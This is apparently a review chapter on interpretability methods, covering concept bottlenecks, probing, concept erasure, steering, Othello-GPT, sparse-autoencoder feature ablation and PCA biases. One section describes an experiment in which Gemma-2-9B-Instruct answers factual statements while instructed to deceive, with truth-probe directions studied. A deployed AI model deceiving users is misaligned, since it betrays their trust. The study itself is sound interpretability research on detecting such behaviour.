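Many recent bottleneck models replace human concept labels with a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a phrase. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that several of these models contain no bottleneck in practice. They compute the concept scores as W_c h, where h is the output of an image network, and apply a linear classifier W_f. The result is

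W_f W_c h = Wh

which is an ordinary linear classifier on h. If W_c has at least as many independent rows as h has numbers, W_f can undo W_c completely, and the choice of concepts has no effect on which classifiers are possible. Tapli and colleagues show that such models reach over 85% accuracy on 100 classes of photographs when the "concepts" are random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

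The scores for sensible concepts may still describe the image, but high accuracy is not evidence that the classifier needs them. Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step into the encoder so that the two matrices no longer merge. They also recommend routinely comparing relevant with irrelevant concepts, which is the same kind of control as GRAM's random ancestors.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that useful models often need some leakage because lists of concepts are rarely complete. If "scales" is missing from the list, for example, the other concepts may not be enough to recognise a reptile. A model without leakage must then be inaccurate, and its concepts still cannot fully explain the label. Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to prefer the less accurate model if both kinds offer only a partial explanation.

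He calls leakage *benign* if the scores preserve the missing information and keep it separate from the part that changes when a user corrects a concept. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the label error when all concepts are set to their true values. The classifier then has to work with correct concepts as well as with the extra information.

He tested this on the bird pictures with only 22 concepts, comparing a model that had 500 additional units with no assigned meaning to an independently trained bottleneck model. The model with the extra units identified the species in 73.3% of cases, compared with 47.6% for the other, and predicted the concepts almost equally well. It also did better when users supplied correct concepts. On average, 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the leak-free model's five largest. Two training runs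 of the leak-free model shared 4.45, whereas a leaky model without the extra loss term shared 2.01 with the leak-free model.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model ignore corrections. They are weaker evidence that the two models reason alike, because the five largest weights do not show how much the rest contribute in total. Five concepts with a weight of 2 each can add 10 to a score, while 500 unnamed units with a weight of 0.1 each can add 50. The lead of 26 percentage points probably comes mostly from the unnamed units.

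Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a local tissue sample, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for tumour grade also encodes whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommended treatment for no medical reason. Benign leakage would prevent this by storing the information elsewhere, but the doctor still could not see it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that hidden shortcuts are a legitimate concern, since they affect neural networks in general. A plot of a leaky model's named units therefore only partly explains its decision, and readers also need to know how much the unnamed units contribute.

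### Does P-NET's importance ranking reflect the disease?

Researchers often present a pathway network as a diagram in which the most important genes and pathways stand out. P-NET, trained on data from 1,013 patients with prostate cancer, has 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways in six layers. Each unit's importance score comes from DeepLIFT, a method that divides a prediction among the units that contributed to it. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) tests how far these scores depend on the disease.

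They first retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate, and many units kept similar scores, but other units' scores changed. In two layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network usually ranked second. When several genes carry the same information, the starting weights can determine which of them a network relies on. In DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, correlations between the scores from different runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98.

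Esser-Skala and Fortelny then made new data in which every gene had a mutation and extra copies if the cancer had spread, and neither if it had not. All the genes were therefore equally informative, and any one of them was enough for a perfect prediction. Some units in P-NET still scored much higher than others, and the differences were similar across retrainings, so they must have come from the structure of the network.

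Suppose one pathway has 100 genes and another has 10, both carry the same information about the patient, and each gene contributes 0.1 to its pathway's unit. The larger pathway's unit receives a total of 10 and the smaller one's a total of 1, so a plot of raw importance makes the larger pathway look ten times as important.

P-NET's developers tried to correct for the effect of connectivity on importance scores by adjusting each score for the unit's number of direct connections. But this adjustment doesn't account for indirect inputs. For example, two broad pathways may each have two subpathways, but if the subpathways contain 50 genes each in one and 5 each in the other, the first pathway draws on 100 genes and the second on 10. Even after the adjustment, a unit's importance was strongly correlated with the number of units that feed into it directly or indirectly.

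In another control, Esser-Skala and Fortelny assigned the labels at random. The networks could no longer predict anything about new patients, but their importance scores were about as large as the originals and again similar from run to run. The correlation with the original scores was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the scores from equally informative genes. They therefore used the shuffled labels as a baseline:

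corrected importance = average with real labels − average with shuffled labels

The averages are taken over the retrained networks after both sets of scores are put on the same scale. The gene for the androgen receptor, which is central to prostate cancer, still had a high score after the correction. TP53, a gene with many functions, had a negative score, so its high raw importance may come mainly from its position in the network.

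They also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. The correlations between the raw scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that the shared wiring was producing similar rankings. After correction they ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. This drop doesn't prove that the corrected scores are right, because different cancers may share some important genes, and subtracting a noisy baseline would also lower the correlations, although averaging over 51 networks reduces that noise. Still, a diagram based on the raw scores would have presented effects of the wiring as facts about the disease.

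### How often researchers run such checks

Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 similar networks and found only one that had been trained repeatedly, and only one whose explanations had been compared with those from shuffled labels. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* covers 86 papers and finds that 56 compared their networks with simpler models such as regressions, but only 22 with other networks built on biological knowledge. Few researchers examined how the choice of pathway database affects the results.

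The review also lists 35 models with fully connected hidden layers that have no biological names. The models' designers rarely explain why they added these layers. Such layers may improve predictions, but they can combine information in ways that the named units do not show. Some researchers have begun to address the instability, for example by comparing how pathways rank across several training runs of DeepBINN. But the review found no study conclusively showing that the activity of named units reflects both the data and the biological knowledge in the wiring.

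## Changing the representation to test whether a concept is used

A network can encode a concept that is useless for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense is the same throughout this subset, it can't help a network choose an answer. They made one similar subset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on random samples of the full collection, equal in size to each subset.

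They then probed all the networks for the three properties, using sentences that varied in them. For one recurrent network, the probe identified tense with 82.93% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.79% after training on past-tense sentences alone, where guessing would give 50%. Across four kinds of network and three properties, holding the property constant during training lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.62 percentage points.

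Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy for tense in this recurrent network dropped from 82% to 61%. Their automatic tense labels also agreed with an existing set of labels in only 89% of cases, so some other tenses probably remained in the subset. To avoid both problems, the researchers used an artificial task in which the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could still identify the strings that contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the main task equally well but encoded the c less clearly, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information they do not need.

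Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by erasing it from the network's activations, replacing it with its value from another input, or pushing the activations along the concept's direction.

### Erasing a concept

Let h be an activation vector and v a concept direction of length 1, usually taken from a linear probe. The product h·v measures how far h lies along v. Erasure subtracts that part:

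h' = h − (h·v)v

Because v·v = 1, the new vector has h'·v = 0. All inputs therefore have the same position along v, and their components at right angles to v are unchanged. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on h' and compares the output with the original. In the camel network with output 2s, erasing along (1, 0) turns (c, s) into (0, s) and leaves the output unchanged, which correctly shows that the network does not use the animal.

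Setting the component along v to zero is sensible only if the activations centre on zero in that direction. If the activations for real inputs lie between 8 and 12 along v, it is better to move them all to the average, with h' = h − ((h − μ)·v)v, where μ is the mean activation vector.

In a wide layer, a new probe can often find the concept again along another direction. *Iterative nullspace projection* therefore repeats the procedure. It trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until linear probes do hardly better than guessing the most common class. After k rounds, the result is

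h' = Pₖ … P₂P₁h, with Pᵢ = I − vᵢvᵢᵀ

If the concept has more than two classes, each round removes one direction per class. The rounds can remove hundreds of directions in total, which may damage a network regardless of what those directions encode. The standard control is to remove the same number of random directions.

### Erasing linguistic properties from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this method to the final layer of BERT. They erased one linguistic property at a time and measured how often the model still predicted the right word at each position. In their first experiment, the word itself was visible in the input, and the intact model was right about 94% of the time. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions.

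| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
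| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The probes found phrase boundaries easily, but erasing that information did not reduce word accuracy. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but the procedure removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and random removal lowered accuracy almost as much.

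Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for the task. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after erasure was only about 0.09 (p = 0.871). But six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the raw accuracies partly reflect how many directions each erasure removed. If importance is measured as the extra damage compared with random removal, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.58, which is still not significant with six properties. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a high probe score does not imply use.

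Even that result depends on the task. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word, so BERT had to infer it from the context. This time, erasing information about where phrases end slightly lowered accuracy, from 57.71% to 56.19%, compared with 57.27% after random removal.

The kinds of mistake BERT made are further evidence that it uses parts of speech. When the word to be predicted was hidden, erasing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT predicted words such as "rotate" and "say" in place of words such as "and" and "of". A model that could no longer distinguish grammatical words from ordinary ones would make these errors, whereas there is no reason to expect general damage to affect conjunctions so much more than nouns.

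### Copying a concept from one input to another

An *interchange intervention* tests a more specific prediction than erasure. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces the base input's position along v with that of the source:

h' = h_base − (h_base·v)v + (h_source·v)v

A coarser version, activation patching, replaces a whole activation with the corresponding one from another run, as Palit and colleagues describe. This transfers everything the activation encodes, so it can show that a component matters but not which of its encoded concepts matters.

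Suppose a network reads clinical notes and recommends a drug. The base note describes heart failure in a patient who is allergic to penicillin, and the source note describes pneumonia in a patient with no allergies. If v carries only the diagnosis, copying it from the source run into the base run should make the network recommend an antibiotic other than penicillin. If the network still recommends a heart drug, the copied part had no effect on the choice. If it recommends penicillin, the copy may also have carried over the absence of an allergy.

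The researcher repeats this for many pairs and reports how often the output matches the prediction. The predicted output should differ from the original outputs of both the base and the source. Otherwise, a network could get a high score by ignoring the copied part or repeating the source's answer.

Interchange can also show that a network uses a concept in the wrong direction. In the camel network with output −1·c + 2·s, a camel in the desert scores 1. Copying c = −1 from another animal raises the score to 3, although the absence of a camel should lower it.

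### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of steering, and its sign determines whether the activations move towards the concept or away from it. Unlike erasure and interchange, steering changes c by the same amount whatever its current value. If α = 2, a camel at c = 1 moves to c = 3, which may never occur in real inputs. Steering is easy to apply and needs no second input, so researchers often use it when they want to control a model as well as explain it.

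### Othello-GPT: a board decoded, drawn and edited

Othello is played on 64 squares, and each move must enclose some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move in 93.29% of cases before training and 0.01% after.

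Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to find out whether the network encoded the board. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong for 1.7% at the best layer, while the same type of probe on an untrained network was wrong for about 26%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board.

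In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Black and white had been so hard to read because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m·t = +1 and white when m·t = −1. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe can fail to find the colour even when the layer encodes both m and t linearly.

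*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a principal component analysis of the probe directions for the different squares arranges them much like the squares on a board. The network had to learn this geometry from the moves. The plot is only evidence of encoding, not of use, and neighbouring squares may have similar directions simply because their discs often change together.

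Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's representation of the board, adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed for one chosen square. Nanda and colleagues used steering instead, adding the probe direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. They tested both methods on 1,000 unfinished games. If the edited board had N legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top N predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

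| Change to one square | Errors without an edit | Nonlinear edit | Adding a probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc changes owner | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should become legal after each edit, so the model's predictions can be checked against them. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, which memorising similar games would not easily explain. Nanda and colleagues also unexpectedly found a direction for the concept of a disc that had just changed owner. Subtracting this direction for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486.

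The network may not use its board representation for every prediction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates this representation and then works out the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the representation in 1,000 late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network combines the representation with simpler shortcuts.

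Other researchers have confirmed the decoding result in more networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe recovers the board even from a one-layer version, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game. These results show that more networks encode the board, but showing that each network uses it requires a separate intervention.

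*MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the steering experiment in networks trained on games with different sets of rules. In one case, the probe directions for two sets of rules were only moderately similar, but directions found under one set steered the board under the other about as accurately as that set's own directions. The angle between two directions therefore did not reliably predict whether they would have the same effect.

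According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), the edits support the claim that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board that plays a part in its predictions, but they do not show that language models understand the world more generally. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a network uses a "world model" only if the state of that model is sufficient to determine the output. Othello-GPT meets this standard only in part if it also relies on shortcuts that bypass the board representation late in the game.

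### Erasing too much and too little

A direction found for one concept can include a second concept that is correlated with it. In the camel network with output 2s, suppose animal and background agree in 90% of the photographs. The average camel is then at (1, 0.8) and the average other animal at (−1, −0.8). To erase the animal, a researcher removes the direction between these averages, v ≈ (0.78, 0.62). This moves a camel in the desert from (1, 1) to about (−0.10, 0.12), and its score falls by 88%, from 2 to 0.24, even though the network doesn't use the animal.

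The erasure has also left the animal perfectly recoverable. All the points now lie on a line, at these positions:

| | In the desert | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Camel | 0.16 | −1.41 |
| Other animal | 1.41 | −0.16 |

In the unbalanced data, the average position is zero for both camels and other animals. A linear probe fitted by ridge regression therefore gets a weight of zero and does no better than guessing. But all four positions are different, so a nonlinear probe can identify the animal every time, and later layers could do the same.

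Later layers of BERT also made an erased property linearly readable again. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that repeated nullspace projection also makes random changes to the representation, and that two alternatives were more targeted. Mean projection, used in the camel example, removes the directions between the class averages. LEACE is designed to hide the concept from linear probes while changing the representation as little as possible. These methods reduce unnecessary damage, but mean projection can still remove a correlated concept, as the camel example shows. In that example, finding the direction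 from balanced photographs would solve the problem, since v would then be (1, 0), but in a real layer researchers can balance only the properties they have thought of.

### Unusual activations and dormant paths

An intervention can also make a network behave in a way that it never does on real inputs. Suppose the output is

y = 2s + max(0, c − 3)

For every real photograph, c is +1 or −1, so the second term is zero and the animal has no effect on the output. Steering a camel with α = 5 moves c to 6 and raises the output by 3, but this does not show that the network uses the animal to classify photographs. To avoid being misled in this way, researchers can keep α small enough that the steered activations stay within the range of real ones, and check whether small changes already have a small effect.

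Keeping an input's position along the concept direction within its usual range is not always enough. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe how copying part of an activation can switch on a path that is normally dormant. A third hidden number, d, added to the camel network shows how this works. Let the activation vector be (c, d, s), where d is zero for every real photograph, and let the output be

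y = 0·c + 4·d + 2·s

Another animal on grass, (−1, 0, −1), scores −2. Copying the value along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a camel adds (1, 1, 0), because the two inputs differ by √2 along this direction. The result is (0, 1, −1), and the output becomes 4 − 2 = 2, which means "camel".

The answer has changed exactly as it should if the network used the animal, but the network never reads c. The camel differs from the other animal in c, and copying along the diagonal direction turns half of that difference into a change in d. Copying c alone has no effect, and neither does copying d alone, since d is zero in both inputs. A researcher who searches for the direction with the largest predicted effect may well find the diagonal one.

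Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in language models as well as in a mathematical example. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an "illusion" is too broad, because it can also include reasonable explanations of a network. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the interventions. The two groups disagree mainly about how to tell a misleading direction from a harmless one. The toy network shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. Checking whether each part of a direction varies on real inputs would expose d, but a concept spread over many units may also have parts that do nothing alone.

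### Other components can compensate

A network may undo or bypass an edit. Li and colleagues expected that changing the representation of the Othello board at a single layer would have little effect, because later layers also take in information from earlier, unedited positions in the move sequence. They therefore edited the last position at one layer, let the network compute the next layer, edited that too, and continued through the final layer.

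Editing more layers makes it harder for the network to compensate for the change, but it also makes the intervention less selective. *MetaOthello* notes that editing every layer steers the network most strongly but may go further than necessary. If a researcher has to edit ten layers to change an answer, the experiment shows that the network can respond to the concept, but not which of those layers it normally relies on.

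### What a positive or negative result supports

A positive result shows that changing this part of this layer changes the output on the tested inputs. To conclude that the network uses the concept, a researcher also needs evidence that the edit spared other information and kept the activations realistic. The output should change in the way expected from the concept, and random edits should have less effect. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) treats causal evidence as conditional on how selective the intervention is for this reason. Even with a positive result, the network may have another route to the same answer, and it may not use the concept for other tasks.

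Truong (2026) points out in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that removing an equal number of random directions controls for the number of dimensions lost. This control does not rule out that the effect comes from removing a correlated concept. It can also be too weak, because activations may vary much more along a probe's direction than along a random one. Researchers should match the size of the change as well as the number of directions.

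A negative result shows only that this intervention at this layer had no detectable effect. The network may have another copy of the concept, may rebuild it in a later layer, or may have finished using it in an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues suggest the last explanation for phrase boundaries in BERT. A negative result is stronger evidence that the network doesn't use the concept if nonlinear probes can't find the concept in any later layer, and if the same method does change the output for a concept known to matter. Parts of speech are such a concept in BERT, since erasing them had a large effect.

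### When the closest features do not carry the effect

*Decodability is Not Causality* examined which smaller features are responsible when erasing a direction changes a model's output. The language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct answered "True" or "False" to factual statements while under instructions to deceive. A known probe direction separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUC of 0.98. Erasing it changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affected the output.

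A sparse autoencoder had divided the activations at this layer into 16,384 features. A feature with activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's score, where w is the probe's weight vector. The researchers ranked the features by |w·dᵢ|, which measures alignment but ignores activation. They also ranked them by gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the balance between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

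They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation vector. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column shows the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
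| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The most aligned features changed few answers, partly because alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A perfectly aligned feature that is never active contributes nothing to the probe's score or the model's answer. When the researchers accounted for activation, 16 features had nearly the same effect as the whole direction. The probe was therefore a useful guide to what the model used, but alignment alone was not.

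The size of the intervention does not explain these differences. Removing the features high in both rankings changed about twice as many answers as removing the most aligned features, although it took away only 5.7% of the activation vector's length, compared with 13.9%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

*Decodability is Not Causality* concludes that the features high in both rankings account for two-thirds of the direction's effect, since 12.1% is two-thirds of 18.1%. This does not follow, because the two interventions may have changed different answers. Removing a feature also removes the part of its vector at right angles to the probe direction, which does not affect the probe's score. Since removing these features changed that score by only about 5%, much of their effect may have come from that part. One could test this by removing the part of each feature along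 the probe direction separately from the rest.

The experiment covers one main task, model, layer and autoencoder, and the autoencoder reproduced the activations imperfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. Palit and colleagues also found that the separation between the features a probe uses and those the model uses varies by concept. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed none of the predicted tokens for toxicity but 25% of them for truthfulness.

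In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings also lowered accuracy, from 40.3% to 33.0%. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Removing more of these features did not always change more answers. The share of answers that changed reached 31% with 96 features removed but fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

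## When visible structure matches the computation and when it does not

PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, regardless of how much those directions affect the output. The most prominent pattern in a PCA plot can therefore have almost no effect on the output. In some well-tested cases, though, the network did compute with the pattern researchers saw.

### Spread and readout weight

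Suppose that an output is a weighted sum of hidden quantities that vary independently of each other:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

If xᵢ has a standard deviation of σᵢ, then

variance of y = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …

Each quantity matters to the output according to |wᵢ|σᵢ, its spread times its readout weight. PCA ranks the same quantities by σᵢ alone.

A network that scores scans for signs of a tumour might have one hidden quantity that reflects which scanner took the image, with a standard deviation of 10 and a weight of 0.01, and another that reflects the texture of the tissue, with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. The scanner contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the spread of the output and the texture contributes 1 × 1 = 1, so the texture accounts for 99% of the output's variance. In the layer, however, the scanner accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variance. A plot of the layer drawn to scale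 therefore shows a long, thin streak, with differences between scanners along its length and differences in texture across its width.

If the output depends on the layer through one weighted sum, a researcher can multiply each quantity by its weight before plotting, which gives the two a spread of 0.1 and 1. Earlier layers have no single weight, because the layers after them respond differently to different inputs, so the gradient has to take its place. Wang and colleagues collect gradients in a matrix that resembles the covariance matrix of PCA:

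G = average of g gᵀ

Here g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to one token's activation vector. The loss is most sensitive to changes along the leading eigenvectors of G. But ranking by sensitivity alone can mislead in the opposite way, because a quantity with a weight of 100 that never varies would come first yet contribute nothing to the differences between outputs.

### Two features, one of them visible

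Ordinary training can produce this mismatch between spread and importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks with two outputs on lists of 32 binary numbers. The first output was the value of a single input, which is easy to learn. The second was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is much harder. The remaining inputs were noise. By the end of training, the networks got both outputs right on all held-out data.

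Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of a layer's variance each feature explains by predicting the activations from the feature's value, as an encoding probe does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed in each. Anyone who saw only this plot would think the network did something very simple.

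When the researchers reduced the layer to its first two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but only at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat more clearly than PCA, but this advantage disappeared once the networks had to learn enough other easy features.

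Lampinen and colleagues then pushed the activations along each feature's direction. Each push could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answer about the other feature, so the network used both. The hard feature needed a smaller push, as expected from the formula above. If the two outputs vary equally and one feature has a tenth of the other's variance, its readout weight must be about 3.2 (√10) times as large.

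Part of the cause is the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were getting better at the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the two but did not close it.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, it can combine "at least one" with "not both", or "only the first" with "only the second". These methods leave different intermediate results in the layer, and a network that mixes them spreads the variance over several directions. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance explained by every possible pattern of the relevant inputs. When they used this measure and trained the hard feature first, the gap vanished.

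Features present in 10% of the inputs also accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because they are trained on them more often. Part of the difference, though, would arise even if both features shifted the activations equally far. A feature that is present in a share p of the inputs and shifts the activations by a distance D adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. This is 0.25D² for p = 0.5 and 0.09D² for p = 0.1. For a disease that affects 1% of patients it is about 0.01D², so the disease could shift the activations as far as a common one does and still be almost invisible in a PCA plot.

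Simple features are not always exaggerated, so one can't correct for this by assuming that they are. In one set of experiments with pictures of objects, colour, the easiest property, accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks. In ResNets, whose layers add their results to a running total, shape accounted for the most, although these networks also learned colour first. In the networks with binary inputs, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one under some training settings.

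The bias also affects comparisons between networks. A common method checks whether two networks place the same pairs of inputs close together. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

Interventions do not solve the problem by themselves either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually intervene on directions they have already found with PCA, clustering or regression. An experiment on the two clusters would correctly confirm that the network uses the easy feature, but it would not reveal the hard one. In this small network, a researcher would notice that something was missing because nothing in the plot accounts for the second output. A large model has too many kinds of behaviour for anyone to notice so easily which remain unexplained.

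An extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data. Each step produces another encrypted result, and the intermediate values look meaningless until someone decrypts them. The technique is generally too slow for practical use, but it shows that a system can compute correctly without any structure that a plot or a simple probe would reveal.

### A circle that adds numbers

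Modular addition works like addition on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. It is a good test case because a well-known method does it with a circle, so researchers know in advance what a meaningful picture would look like.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It saw 30% of all pairs during training and learned to add nearly all the others correctly. Its first step is to look up an embedding of 128 numbers for each input. In some planes of this space, the embeddings lie on a circle, with the number a at

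(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113

The whole number k is the frequency. It sets how many times one goes round the circle while counting from 0 to 113. To add b to a, the network has to add their angles, and two identities from school trigonometry do this:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It can then score each possible answer c with

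cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. With only one circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Adding the scores from several circles therefore singles out the correct answer.

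A plot of the embeddings shows only how the network represents its inputs, so Nanda and colleagues followed the calculation through the rest of the network. The weights from the hidden neurons to the outputs consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies w. The sines and cosines of w(a+b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions.

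They also changed the activations. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, which was already tiny. Removing those directions and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the ln 113, or about 4.73, that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss considerably, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm.

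Even in this network, the picture did not match the computation exactly. The embeddings contained a sixth frequency of noticeable size that the later parts hardly used. The network also began to rely on the five frequencies before they stood out clearly in the embeddings. From about epoch 1,400 of training, removing them from the outputs increasingly hurt performance on the training data, but the embeddings became much more concentrated on a few frequencies only after epoch 9,400. A plot of the embeddings between those epochs would have made the mechanism look less developed than it was.

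### Similar circles, different algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) found that a circle in the embeddings does not reveal which calculation the network performs. They trained two similar transformers to add numbers on a 59-hour clock. One had ordinary attention, which lets the network multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, as the trigonometric identities require. The other had fixed attention weights, so it could only add the two embeddings before the next layer. Both networks learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles.

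The first network used the method just described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The second used one that they call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls on. The score for an answer c is

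|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 4, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 all make 8. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.5 and 0. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a single Pizza circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

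This difference makes it possible to identify the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle in the second network's embeddings, removed everything else and compared the network's output scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. They also compared the gradients of the score with respect to the two input embeddings. The Pizza algorithm treats its two inputs alike, so a small change to either embedding should affect the score in the same way. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.99 in the second network and 0.33 in the first.

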